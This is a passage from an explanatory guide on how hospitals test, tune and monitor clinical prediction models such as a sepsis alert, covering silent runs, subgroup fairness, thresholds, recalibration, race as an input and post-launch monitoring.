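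A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 even though another definition of sepsis gives 0.85. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC but fewer correct alerts than Sepsis-3, because SEP-1 cases are rarer. The AUROC varies more among patients admitted from the emergency department to a ward, at 0.84 under SEP-1, 0.75 under Sepsis-3 and 0.69 under the surveillance definition. A hospital should choose the definition that best matches the patients it wants staff to find, and test the model against at least one other to see whether its conclusions hold.

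Somebody then has to read records by hand, because a computer can apply a definition perfectly and still label the wrong patients. Dutta and colleagues confirmed their definitions on 35 randomly chosen records. If they drew those records from all visits, only about one of the patients would have had sepsis. Even if all 35 labels were right, the true error rate could be as high as about 9%.

A more useful sample would deliberately include patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, patients with sepsis whom it missed, patients it flagged who had no sepsis label, and some patients with neither an alert nor a label who died or went to intensive care. The last group would include ill patients whom nobody tested. Two clinicians should read each record without knowing the score, and the sample should contain extra patients from the subgroups of concern. Reviewing fifty records from kidney patients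 might show that the sepsis definition counts their usual creatinine level as new organ failure, which no accuracy measure would reveal.

### Discarding the scores that came too late

Even when the label is correct, an alert may come too late to be useful, because the score may cross the threshold only after a doctor has ordered antibiotics. To exclude these late alerts, testers can find the first order in each record that shows suspicion of sepsis and drop every later score.

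Dutta and colleagues did this with three kinds of order. When they dropped the scores that followed an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall. This was largely a product of the study design, because sepsis onset under Sepsis-3 is the time of the culture or the antibiotics, and the main analysis already left out scores after onset. They still take the result as a good sign, since version 1 had done much worse in a similar test.

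When they dropped the scores that followed the first order for lactate, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The lower figure is more informative because a lactate test is often an early sign that a clinician is worried. The drop suggests that some of the model's apparent performance came from information that accumulated after staff had begun to act. The AUPRC rose to 0.38, perhaps because the analysis then covered fewer and sicker patients, so neither measure can simply be compared with its value for all visits.

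Imaging products need a similar check. A hospital testing software that detects collapsed lungs should separate X-rays taken before treatment from those that already show a chest drain.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold is worth choosing only at this stage, because the earlier scores and labels would have given the wrong one. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 9 gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3. At that threshold, the model would have flagged about 42,000 visits in 24 weeks, or 250 a day across the nine hospitals. About 4,800 of those patients had sepsis and 37,000 didn't, and the model would have missed about 1,000 cases. A quarter of the correct alerts would have come less than an hour before the onset of sepsis.

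A silent run measures how many alerts the model would generate each day, which an AUROC of 0.89 doesn't show. Staff who see that number can say whether they would answer the alerts.

Dutta and colleagues also found that the best threshold for patients admitted through the emergency department was 18. At that threshold, the model caught 69% of cases and about one alert in five was correct, but 36% of all these patients would have triggered an alert. A hospital couldn't apply this threshold from the moment of arrival, because nobody knows then who will be admitted. It could set one threshold for the emergency department and another for the wards.

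### Comparing the subgroups

The overall threshold can look acceptable and still fail one group of patients, so the comparison between subgroups comes after it. The results for Sepsis-3 at Mass General Brigham include:

| Group | Visits | With sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 138,082 | 3.3% | 0.88 |
| Black | 23,709 | 2.1% | 0.92 |
| Asian | 6,940 | 3.0% | 0.91 |
| Multiracial or other race | 2,268 | 1.6% | 0.90 |
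| Race not known | 27,495 | 2.1% | 0.92 |
| Hispanic | 31,810 | 1.7% | 0.92 |
| Most urgent triage level | 1,245 | 18.2% | 0.74 |
| Less urgent triage level | 25,534 | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| Academic hospitals | 85,513 | 3.9% | 0.88 |
| Community hospitals | 101,766 | 2.3% | 0.90 |
| Critical access hospitals (very small and remote) | 11,215 | 0.9% | 0.89 |
| Emergency patients sent home | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 |
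| Emergency patients admitted | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 |

The model did not perform badly in any ethnic group. But its AUROC falls as patients get sicker, and in two-thirds of visits the emergency department sent the patient home. Hardly any of those patients had sepsis. If Black patients went home more often than White patients, which their lower sepsis rate makes plausible, their AUROC would be higher for that reason alone. A fairer test would compare Black and White patients within the admitted group, and compare the model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it caught) in each group at the threshold of 9. With 495 cases in Black patients, the sensitivity estimate for them would be accurate to within three or four percentage points.

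The main table has no rows for age or comorbidity. The omission of age is odd, because half of the septic patients were 69 or older, and at other hospitals near Boston the untuned model did much worse in people over 69. The data for both splits should have been available, since the model uses age and diagnoses as inputs.

### Writing down what would stop the launch

A stopping rule draws on all of these steps, but the hospital has to write it before the silent run begins. By the end of the run, people will have spent a year on the purchase, and almost any result can be explained away. For a sepsis alert, the rule might say that the launch stops if:

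- the model catches fewer than 60% of cases overall, or fewer than 50% in any subgroup with at least 100 cases;
- it raises more alerts per shift than the nurses have agreed to answer;
- it does net harm in any of those subgroups at the threshold that clinicians chose;
- the hand check finds that more than one label in ten is wrong.

The numbers are illustrative, and clinicians should set their own. The rule must also specify who can stop the launch and what happens when a subgroup has too few cases to judge.

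The Boston test shows how much such a rule matters. Dutta and colleagues chose two targets in advance to guide the choice of threshold: a sensitivity of at least 80%, or a positive predictive value of at least 15%. At a score of 9 the model met the first but not the second, and probably no threshold met both across all visits. A hospital that required both would have stopped, while one that accepted either would have gone ahead. The researchers concluded that frequent false alarms may limit the model's usefulness unless hospitals choose the threshold carefully.

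For a language-model tool, clinicians rate a sample of its hidden drafts, and the rule sets a limit on dangerous errors in each subgroup. A silent run of any tool tests only the model, so it can't show whether nurses will ignore the alerts or trust them too much.

### Patients whose ethnicity nobody recorded

At Mass General Brigham, 13.9% of visits had no known race and 3.5% had no known ethnicity (Hispanic or not). There were more sepsis cases among patients of unknown race (572) than among Black patients (495), so leaving out patients with missing data, though simplest, would drop many cases from the test.

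Patients with missing data also differ from the rest. Sepsis was about one and a half times as common among those of unknown ethnicity as among all patients, possibly because staff can't ask a patient who arrives unconscious. It was less common than average among those of unknown race, some of whom may be Hispanic patients who found that no race category fitted them. Were and colleagues point out that the share of missing records can differ widely between racial groups in the same dataset, so leaving them out can shrink one group much more than another.

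A hospital should first try to fill in missing ethnicity data from earlier visits, from the family doctor's records or by asking the patient, and record the source of each answer. Patients whose ethnicity remains unknown should have their own row in every table. Software can estimate ethnicity from surname and address, which may be good enough for a rough average across thousands of people, but it misclassifies many individuals, and these errors tend to hide differences in the model's performance between ethnic groups.

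The hospital can also work out how much the missing ethnicity records could change the result. Suppose the model caught 82% of the 495 cases in Black patients, or 406, and that one in ten of the 572 cases with no recorded ethnicity was also in a Black patient, which adds 57. If the model missed all 57, its sensitivity in Black patients would be 74%, and if it caught them all, 84%. Finding out those patients' ethnicity is worth the effort if a sensitivity of 74% would stop the launch; otherwise, the missing records don't affect the decision.

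### Grouping patients by their other illnesses

Unlike age, comorbidity has no standard bands, and every way of grouping patients by it hides some differences between them. The simplest method is to group patients by their number of chronic illnesses, for example none, one, two or three, and four or more. This is easy to explain, and it revealed PREDICT's failure in older Dutch women with breast cancer, but it gives mild asthma the same weight as liver failure.

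A comorbidity index gives more weight to serious illnesses. The Charlson index, which hospitals have used for decades, gives one point for diabetes, two for moderate or severe kidney disease and six for metastatic cancer. Researchers designed it to predict death, so patients with the same score have a similar risk of dying but may have little else in common. For example, a heart patient with diabetes and a kidney patient both score two, but their blood tests would affect a sepsis model differently.

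Grouping patients by organ system gets closest to the cause of the errors. For a sepsis model, the useful groups are patients whose illness or treatment alters the model's inputs: those with kidney disease, liver disease or clotting disorders, and those on treatments that suppress the immune system. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with two or more illnesses and no sepsis, and 200 of them have kidney disease. The model's specificity is 48% in those 200 and 80% in the rest, close to what Chaganti and colleagues found. A table that grouped patients only by number of illnesses would show 74% for all 1,000, which looks like a mild decline.

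It seems best to group patients by organ system for illnesses that the hospital suspects may affect the model's performance, and by number of illnesses to catch problems that nobody foresaw. The organ groups will overlap because a patient can belong to several, so the analyst should compare each group with the patients who don't have that illness.

Either method can misclassify patients in two ways. Discharge codes include complications, so a woman whose kidneys failed because of sepsis would count as a kidney patient. The analyst should use only illnesses recorded before the patient arrived. Patients who have never visited the hospital will have no illnesses on record, and need a separate category from patients whom doctors know to be healthy.

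### How many hospitals test

McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that in 2023, 61% of American hospitals that used predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Chang and colleagues report 82% and 74% for 2024, which seem to contradict McDill's figures.

Hospitals did not improve that much in a year, and the survey question was the same both times. It asked what share of its models the hospital had evaluated on its own data, with answers from "all" to "none". The lower figures almost certainly count only the hospitals that answered "all" or "most", while the higher ones include those that answered "some" or "few". Chang and colleagues publish both counts for both years:

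| Hospitals that tested... | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

The 63% differs slightly from the 61% in the earlier study, probably because the two teams handled missing answers differently. The share of hospitals that test at all has hardly changed, but those that do are testing more of their models. MedTech Dive quotes the team behind the 2023 figures expressing concern that 56% of hospitals had not reported evaluating their models for bias. On the fuller count, about half of those hospitals had tested at least a few models.

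Even so, hospitals probably test less than the figures suggest. Hospitals reported the figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and the 2023 team acknowledged that hospitals may have overstated their testing. In 2024, 21% of respondents did not know whether anyone had tested for bias. The question's example of a bias test is equal false-alarm rates "across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors", but a hospital that had compared only men with women could still say yes. The question also did not distinguish a test before launch from one a year later.

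Independent hospitals test for bias the least. In 2024, 31% of them had tested all or most of their models, against 62% of hospitals that belong to a larger system. The gap has nearly doubled since 2023, when the figures were 30% and 46%. Critical access hospitals also trail other hospitals (47% against 60%), and customers of the smaller record vendors trail those of the market leader (45% against 64%). According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that build their own models test more than those that buy them. Buyers have more need to test, because they know less about the training data.

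Researchers suggest that some hospitals don't test AI for accuracy and bias because of cost, too little technical skill, no financial reward, an underestimate of the possible harm, and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

### Should every hospital test for itself?

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, doubt that it makes sense for thousands of organizations to repeat the same work. They point out that hospitals rely on state licenses instead of examining each new doctor's competence from scratch, but no comparable agency licenses AI. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and an independent bias audit may be beyond the means of many.

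Hospitals also have a statistical reason to share testing. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that single-site trials typically include too few older patients and too few ethnic minority patients to support firm conclusions about either group. It also warns that simply pooling data from several sites introduces bias, because workflows and patients differ between sites.

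Those differences are the reason to test models locally. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* uses version 1 of Epic's sepsis model to show that testing on the wrong population can make a model look successful when it is not. Evidence from places unlike the large academic centers is scarce. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found 14 studies of predictive models, only one of which tested a model somewhere other than where it was built.

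The comparison with a medical license also has a weakness, because a doctor is the same person at every hospital, while a model that each buyer refits differs between hospitals. A central laboratory could test the version that Epic ships, but not the version that Mass General Brigham refitted.

Americans also disagree about who should run such a laboratory. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories. Palmieri and colleagues report that the Biden administration was sympathetic to the idea, and that the Trump administration opposes it because it worries that a coalition with so many companies could entrench the dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator. The FDA could do the work, but it would need a much larger budget.

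Splitting the testing between shared and local work seems better than doing it all one way. Hospitals should share the vendor questions, the audit of the label and the measurement of sensitivity in small subgroups, because these need expertise or large numbers of patients. Each hospital still has to check that its own data reach the model correctly, read a few dozen records, count the alerts and set a threshold.

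The two critical access hospitals in the Boston system show what a small hospital can test with its own data and where it needs help. Together they had 11,215 visits and 102 sepsis cases in 24 weeks. If they were equal in size, each had about 5,500 visits without sepsis, enough to measure the false-alarm rate to within about one point. But each had only about 50 sepsis cases, enough to measure a sensitivity of around 80% only to within 11 points, and neither had nearly enough visits to refit the model. The hospital system did the work they couldn't do alone. An independent hospital of the same size has nobody to do this, but a regional network or a state hospital association could fill that role.

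Whoever tests the model has to repeat the test, because a vendor's update, a new laboratory machine or a change in how staff code an illness can each invalidate a good result. The hospital is usually the only one that knows about a new machine or a coding change.

### Guidance and free tools

The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to match their effort to the risk, checking tools that drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork, and to use existing quality and safety committees where they can. In 2026 CHAI published playbooks, including one on managing outside vendors, and in June the Joint Commission began certifying hospitals for responsible use of AI. It designed the certificate to suit small rural clinics as well as large systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). In August, Hackensack Meridian Health became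 the first health system to earn it (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). That same week, URAC, another accreditor, announced its first AI accreditations, for three organizations (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*).

The Joint Commission's certificate is voluntary and covers the hospital's procedures, such as governance, monitoring and bias reduction. It does not validate individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certified hospital could still be running a model that fails its oldest patients, though it should be more likely to find out. Palmieri and colleagues also expect courts to consult the guidance when deciding what counts as reasonable care, which would put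 small hospitals that can't follow it in a difficult position.

Hospitals can audit a model with free software. Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, calculate error rates for each subgroup, and Epic's seismometer package lets hospitals check models on their own data. An analyst who has a table of scores, outcomes and patient traits can use any of the three to produce subgroup results in a few days. Building that table takes much longer, and none of the programs can check whether the outcomes in it are correct. Hospitals can also ask the vendor to fill in CHAI's model card template.

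## What to do when a subgroup fares worse

If a hospital's silent run shows that a model works worse for one group of patients, the hospital has seven options, listed in order of how much they require from the vendor.

| Option | Needed from the vendor | Local data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the product | Nothing | The subgroup test | Everyone loses the tool |
| Exclude the group | A way to block some patients | A reliable record of who is in the group | The group gets no benefit |
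| Change the threshold for everyone | Access to the alert setting | Scores and outcomes for all patients | Other groups get more errors |
| Set thresholds by group | Separate settings, or exported scores | Enough ill patients in each group | It can't separate ill from well patients any better |
| Recalibrate the scores | Exported risks, and a way to display corrected ones | Outcomes at several levels of risk | The ranking within the group stays the same |
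| Tune the model locally | The vendor's refitting software | Often tens of thousands of records | The model learns local faults |
| Ask the vendor to retrain | Full cooperation | Evidence of the gap | It is slow, and the hospital must test again |

### Refusing the product or excluding the group

Refusing the model makes sense when it does net harm overall. If it helps most patients, refusal takes that help away, and excluding the subgroup may be better. In the earlier example, the net benefit per 1,000 patients was 57.5 in group A and −8.5 in group B, where the condition was rare. If four in five patients belong to group A, the model's net benefit is about 44 per 1,000 when the hospital uses it for everyone and 46 when it excludes group B. But raising group B's threshold until 47% of its alerts are correct would do better than exclusion, because it would bring that group's net benefit to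 about +6.

A less accurate model can also be better for a group than no model. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues built diabetes models with and without ethnicity as an input. The model without ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian and Black participants, but it still improved the Asian group's score by about 23 per 10,000 compared with using no model. The version with ethnicity improved it by 55. If a hospital had excluded Asian patients because the first model underestimated their risk, they would have lost the improvement of 23 per 10,000.

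Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, defend temporarily excluding a group from a tool's use if the group was rare in the training data and the tool could harm its members. They argue that waiting until the tool works equally well for everyone would cause avoidable deaths among the patients it already serves well. *Generalization*, an article on clinical AI for patients, warns that repeatedly excluding marginalized groups could prolong injustice, especially when the hospital defines them by a social rather than biological category.

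Excluding young children from software that reads adult X-rays is based on known differences in anatomy, whereas excluding Black patients would be based on a category that predicts the model's errors only roughly, and could breach non-discrimination law. Excluded patients may also get worse care than before if the software moves other people's scans ahead of theirs. A hospital that excludes a group should therefore guarantee its members an equally prompt human reading, keep collecting their results and set a date to reconsider the exclusion.

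### Changing the threshold

Lowering the threshold for everyone is the easiest change, but most of the extra false alarms can fall on other patients. In the marker example, lowering the threshold from 5.9 to 5 caught 154 more ill patients but added 618 false alarms, all in the majority group. That may be acceptable if an alert only prompts a nurse to look at a chart.

A separate threshold for each group avoids much of that drawback. An analyst sets each threshold by finding the score that would have caught the desired share of the group's past ill patients. With only 30 ill patients, a target of 80% allows six misses, so one or two unusual patients can shift the threshold considerably. The hospital also has to know each patient's group. *OxEnsemble* (2025) points out that this is a problem in imaging, because the image doesn't come with a group label. A hospital could link the software to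 its records, but some patients will have no ethnicity recorded.

Some countries already use separate thresholds for men and women in bowel cancer screening. The fecal immunochemical test measures blood in a stool sample, and people above a threshold usually have a colonoscopy. Women with cancer are more likely than men with cancer to fall below a shared threshold. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) compares the UK's single threshold of 120 micrograms per gram with Sweden's thresholds of 40 for women and 80 for men. Sweden's approach made cancer detection more equal, but more people had colonoscopies that found no cancer.

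Abdulrahman and Trengove write that nearly 25% of the Swedish women whom a shared threshold would have cleared had cancer. That is implausibly high for a screening programme, and the figure is probably the share of cancers found in women that fell below the men's threshold.

One recommendation is to adjust a tool's threshold for a subgroup only if the tool underdiagnoses that subgroup, the follow-up is low-risk and a person can catch mistakes. Colonoscopy is largely a low-risk follow-up. In one trial with about 12,000 colonoscopies, nobody had a perforated bowel or died within 30 days. A threshold that led directly to surgery would not meet the low-risk condition.

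#### Levelling down

A hospital could also have made bowel screening more equal by raising the threshold for men until the test missed as many cancers in men as in women. This is **levelling down**, closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. Abdulrahman and Trengove reject it even though it would mean fewer colonoscopies. *The ideal of equal health revisited*, a paper on health ethics, illustrates the objection with the example of blinding sighted people to make them equal with the blind.

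Automatic fairness methods can unintentionally level down, closing the gap between groups by making results worse. For example, a model that flags nobody has no gap in sensitivity, because its sensitivity is zero in every group. *OxEnsemble* therefore recommends a minimum performance for every group in medicine, and *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* concludes that the objection to levelling down rules out many popular fairness methods. A hospital can check for this by comparing each group's results before and after a fix, since the size of the gap alone doesn't show which group changed.

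The objection is weaker when capacity is limited, because one more place for an underserved group means one fewer for somebody else. Equal performance also isn't always the right goal. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) defend algorithms that work better for disadvantaged groups, even though such algorithms fail the standard fairness tests.

### Recalibrating the scores

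Recalibration corrects the risks a model reports without changing the model itself. An analyst takes past patients whose outcomes are known and fits a formula that turns each original risk *p* into a corrected one. The formula uses the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which keeps the corrected risk between 0 and 100%:

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × original log-odds

The intercept *a* moves all the risks up or down, and the slope *b* spreads them apart or draws them together. A perfectly calibrated model needs no correction, so *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.

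*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* (Behmard, Koshechkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether kidney disease will worsen within five years. Among Black patients with a predicted risk of about 28%, the disease worsened in about 36%. The study is useful only as an illustration, because the researchers simulated some of the patients, and the paper gives the share of Black patients whose disease worsened as 28% in one place and 34.5% in another.

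Calculating the formula's two constants requires at least two points, so suppose that 12% of the Black patients with a predicted risk of 10% also got worse. The log-odds are −0.944 and −2.197 for the predicted risks of 28% and 10%, and −0.575 and −1.992 for the observed rates of 36% and 12%. The slope is then (−0.575 + 1.992) ÷ (−0.944 + 2.197) = 1.13, and the intercept is −0.575 + 1.13 × 0.944 = 0.49. In practice, an analyst would fit both constants to all the patients at once.

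The table applies the correction to 1,000 invented patients in this group.

| Original risk | Corrected risk | Patients | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 400 | 48 |
| 20% | 25% | 250 | 63 |
| 28% | 36% | 150 | 54 |
| 40% | 51% | 120 | 61 |
| 60% | 72% | 80 | 58 |

With an alert threshold of 30%, the original model flags the 200 patients in the bottom two rows and catches 119 of the 284 who get worse (42%). After recalibration, it also flags the 150 patients in the middle row and catches 173 (61%). False alarms rise from 81 to 177, and the share of alerts that are correct falls from 60% to 49%. If 30% is the right threshold, recalibration is worthwhile because net benefit rises from 84 to 97 per 1,000 patients.

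For this decision, the hospital could have achieved the same result by lowering the group's threshold to about 23% on the original scale, but recalibration also makes the risk correct for other uses, such as telling a patient her chances or ranking everyone on a shared list. Recalibration doesn't change the order of patients within the group, so the group's AUROC stays the same.

Recalibration can also take care away from patients. The original model in Behmard and colleagues' study overstated White patients' risk. Using separate models for Black and White patients made alerts about equally reliable, at 64%. It raised sensitivity from 52% to 61% in Black patients but lowered it from 46% to 33% in White patients. Ismukhamedova and colleagues flagged Black patients for recalibration because an intensive-care model overstated their risk by an average of 2.4 percentage points, so the correction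 could lower a minority's scores too. Before correcting scores, a hospital should find out whether a high score brings patients more help or less.

#### One correction for all patients

Applying the same correction to every patient can improve calibration on average but worsen it for a subgroup. *Development and validation of a prediction model for cardiovascular–kidney–metabolic syndrome progression* reports a correction with a slope of 1.20 that improved calibration in most subgroups. In patients without high blood pressure, predictions were already slightly too extreme before the correction, with a calibration slope of 0.93 (1 is ideal). The correction made them more extreme, lowering the slope to 0.78, though it brought these patients' average predicted risk closer to their actual risk.

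Recalibration often works well across populations. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* tested four diabetes risk scores in African migrants, Swedes and middle-aged people in Soweto, and refitting the intercept and slope largely corrected all four scores. After refitting, FINDRISK was the most accurate score in the migrants and the Swedes but the least accurate in Soweto, so a hospital comparing products should recalibrate each one before choosing.

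But recalibrating with two constants can't correct every fault. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* discusses a test of PREVENT, a set of American heart-risk equations, in 2.5 million veterans. The equations were well calibrated overall but underestimated risk in Black veterans, and recalibration only partly corrected this. One possible reason is that the equations treat all deaths from other causes as one category, although those causes differ between groups.

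### Tuning the model on local records

Local tuning changes the model's weights, so unlike recalibration it can improve the ranking of patients. Some vendors provide software for this, as Epic does for version 2 of its sepsis model. Local tuning needs far more data than recalibration, and the results can still be uneven.

Kaiser Permanente Southern California built a pancreatic cancer risk model on records from 2007 to 2017. The model uses age, abdominal pain, weight change and two blood tests to predict whether a patient will develop the cancer within 18 months. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, refitted it on 801,239 patients from 2018 and 2019, then tested it on 350,677 patients from 2020, of whom 253 developed the cancer.

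Refitting raised the C-index from 0.81 to 0.83 when the researchers filled in missing results with the method they thought most practical. The C-index is a version of the AUROC for outcomes that develop over time. Screening the 2,877 patients with the highest scores would have found 52 of the cancers instead of 37. The table gives the refitted model's results by ethnic group.

| Group | Patients | Cancers | Cancers per 10,000 | C-index | Cancers in the top 1% of the group's scores |
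|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 141,329 | 115 | 8.1 | 0.81 | 25 (22%) |
| Black | 32,951 | 36 | 10.9 | 0.82 | 6 (17%) |
| Hispanic | 123,028 | 79 | 6.4 | 0.83 | 17 (22%) |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 41,001 | 21 | 5.1 | 0.87 | 6 (29%) |

The model ranked Black patients about as well as White patients, but its calibration was worst for them, as it had been in the original data. Chen and colleagues say this is likely because Black patients had cancer more often, so a model fitted to everyone together underestimated their risk. Refitting on another 801,239 patients did not change that, because the model still had no input that captured the difference. The researchers recommend recalibrating separately for each group, though with only 36 cancers among Black patients, a correction for them would be rough.

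The 17% in the table also understates the problem, because it is based on the top 1% within each ethnic group. Black patients' scores are too low, so a health system that screened the top 1% of all patients would probably include too few of them.

#### How tuning reproduces a skew

A hospital's own records can be more skewed than the vendor's. In the marker example, a vendor whose data were 10% minority patients would get a single cut-off of about 5.8, which catches 58% of ill minority patients. Refitting the model at a hospital where the minority is 3% of patients would raise the cut-off to about 5.94, which catches 52%. Refitting at a hospital where the minority is 30% of patients would catch 73%, but with more false alarms in the majority. Refitting on local records therefore tends to help groups that are common at the hospital and harm those that are rare there.

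Real models also work better for patients like those they are tuned on. At the seven Toronto hospitals, Subasri and colleagues found that the more community hospital data they used to tune a model, the worse it did at academic hospitals. Tuning on data from hospitals of the same type improved results at every hospital but one, where the model did best when the researchers left out another hospital's data. A network with one large hospital and several small ones should test a tuned model at each site.

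Tuning also builds in any difference in how often staff tested each group, so a hospital should first check the labels by hand, especially for the group that fares worse.

### Asking the vendor to retrain

Usually only the vendor can change the label, add inputs or collect data from many more patients in a small group. A request to the vendor is more useful if the hospital explains what it thinks went wrong. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* proposes predicting a different outcome if the labels are biased, and using separate models or additional inputs if the same measurements mean different things in different groups. The hospital can support its request with counts of detected and missed patients, without sending any patient records.

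If the vendor can't get more data, it can retrain the model with more weight on existing patients from the group, or with a requirement that error rates be similar across groups. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* recommends these methods for organizations that can retrain a model, and adjusting thresholds for organizations that use a vendor's fixed product.

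Published studies probably overstate how well methods for reducing bias work. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published by November 2022, and 85% reported that their method reduced bias. None had tested the method in real clinical use, and researchers are probably more likely to publish successes. A hospital that receives a retrained model should repeat the whole silent run, because a change that helps one group may harm another.

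### The argument over race as an input

Separate thresholds and corrections use a patient's race outside the model, but a vendor can also make race an input. The main argument for including it is accuracy. In the diabetes study, the model with ethnicity helped Asian participants more than twice as much as the model without it. Leaving race out also doesn't guarantee that a model ignores it. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from their vital signs alone.

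The main argument against adjusting for race is that race stands in for other things, such as poverty or worse care, and a formula can turn these into a reason for giving less care. Were and colleagues cite a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. It gave lower estimates for Black and Hispanic women, which discouraged them from trying and made another caesarean more likely. Morse, Goldsack and Heavener report in *Improving patient outcomes* that health systems in New York City have begun removing such adjustments, and they want other places to follow.

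*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compares emergency department models with and without race. Adding race left the AUROC at 0.84 but lowered sensitivity from 54% to 43% in Black patients and from 49% to 39% in Hispanic patients. Sensitivity in White patients stayed at about 65%. The model had probably learned that staff admitted Black and Hispanic patients less often than White patients with similar records. The data can't show whether staff were right to do so.

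Whether a model should use race therefore depends partly on the outcome it was trained to predict. If the outcome is a disease that clinicians measure the same way in everyone, including race can correct an underestimate of risk. If it is a decision by staff, such as admission, including race may lead the model to reproduce their bias.

Many people on both sides would rather measure what race stands for, such as income. Were and colleagues would include race itself only when it makes the model fairer and the developers understand why. Adding other information doesn't always help. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* notes that adding nine clinical variables to a British heart-risk tool did little to reduce the differences in accuracy between ethnic groups. When researchers at Duke University tested the PREVENT equations on 406,230 patients, adding race and social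 circumstances made little difference to the results.

A hospital that has versions of a model with and without race can compare their net benefit in each group. Using race seems reasonable if the label is trustworthy, the score is used to give patients more help, and no group does worse than it would without the model. If any of these conditions is in doubt, the case for leaving race out is stronger.

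### Monitoring after launch

The gap can return, or a new one can open, whichever option a hospital chooses. Roy and colleagues argue that the measure to watch first depends on the decision the score supports. For example, case managers use a readmission score to decide how much support patients need after leaving the hospital. A patient the score misses goes without that support, while a false alarm only wastes resources, so sensitivity in each subgroup is the first measure to watch.

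| What to track in each subgroup | How often | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing scores and inputs | Monthly | A broken data feed or a new form |
| Share of patients who trigger an alert | Monthly | A vendor update, a new laboratory test or different patients |
| Time from alert to response | Monthly | Staff answer some patients' alerts more slowly |
| Sensitivity and positive predictive value | Yearly, or once there are enough cases | The model has become less accurate |
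| Predicted and observed risk in the highest-scoring patients | Yearly | The scores need recalibrating |

These intervals are only suggestions. A hospital with 30 sepsis cases a year in a subgroup will see two or three in a typical month. That is too few to measure sensitivity, but the hospital can still notice if alerts in that group halve.

Hospitals can detect some changes before they know patients' outcomes. Subasri and colleagues compared a model's outputs over rolling 14-day periods with its outputs on earlier data. They detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered a heart-failure blood test, and the AUROC fell by 0.26 in patients with diseases of the nervous system. An upgrade to another blood test caused no shift. After an alarm of this kind, the hospital still has to find out whether patients are worse off.

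A hospital cannot monitor a model's performance by ethnicity if it does not record ethnicity. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) evaluated programs that search, without demographic data, for groups of similar patients for whom a model performs badly. They concluded that these programs are practical for monitoring. Someone must still read the records to work out what the patients in each group have in common.

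#### When treatment hides the model's success

After launch, a good model can look worse because staff act on its alerts and prevent some of the deteriorations it predicted. In a hypothetical hospital, two groups each have 1,000 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. In each group, the model flags 100 patients, including 30 of those 50. Staff respond quickly in group A and prevent half of the 30 deteriorations, but respond too slowly in group B to prevent any.

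| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorations on record | 35 | 50 |
| Flagged beforehand | 15 | 30 |
| Measured sensitivity | 43% | 60% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 15% | 30% |

The model is equally accurate in both groups, but it looks worse in group A, which received better care. A hospital that saw only these figures might lower group A's threshold, when the real problem is the slow response in group B.

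Retraining on these records would teach the model that many patients with group A's warning signs stay well, so it would give them lower scores. Staff would then get fewer alerts for patients who still needed treatment. Subasri and colleagues list such feedback loops among the risks of continual updating.

Measured performance can also be too high, because a false sepsis alert may prompt clinicians to order the culture and antibiotics that make the alert count as correct.

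The best remedy is to withhold alerts from a small random share of patients, which gives an undistorted measurement, but this is hard to justify once a hospital has good evidence that the alerts help. A hospital can instead compare patients who scored just above the threshold with those just below it, as Stanford did with its deterioration alerts, though few subgroups have enough patients near the threshold. It should also keep the records from its silent run, when alerts could not have affected care, and test every update on them for as long as those patients resemble its current patients.
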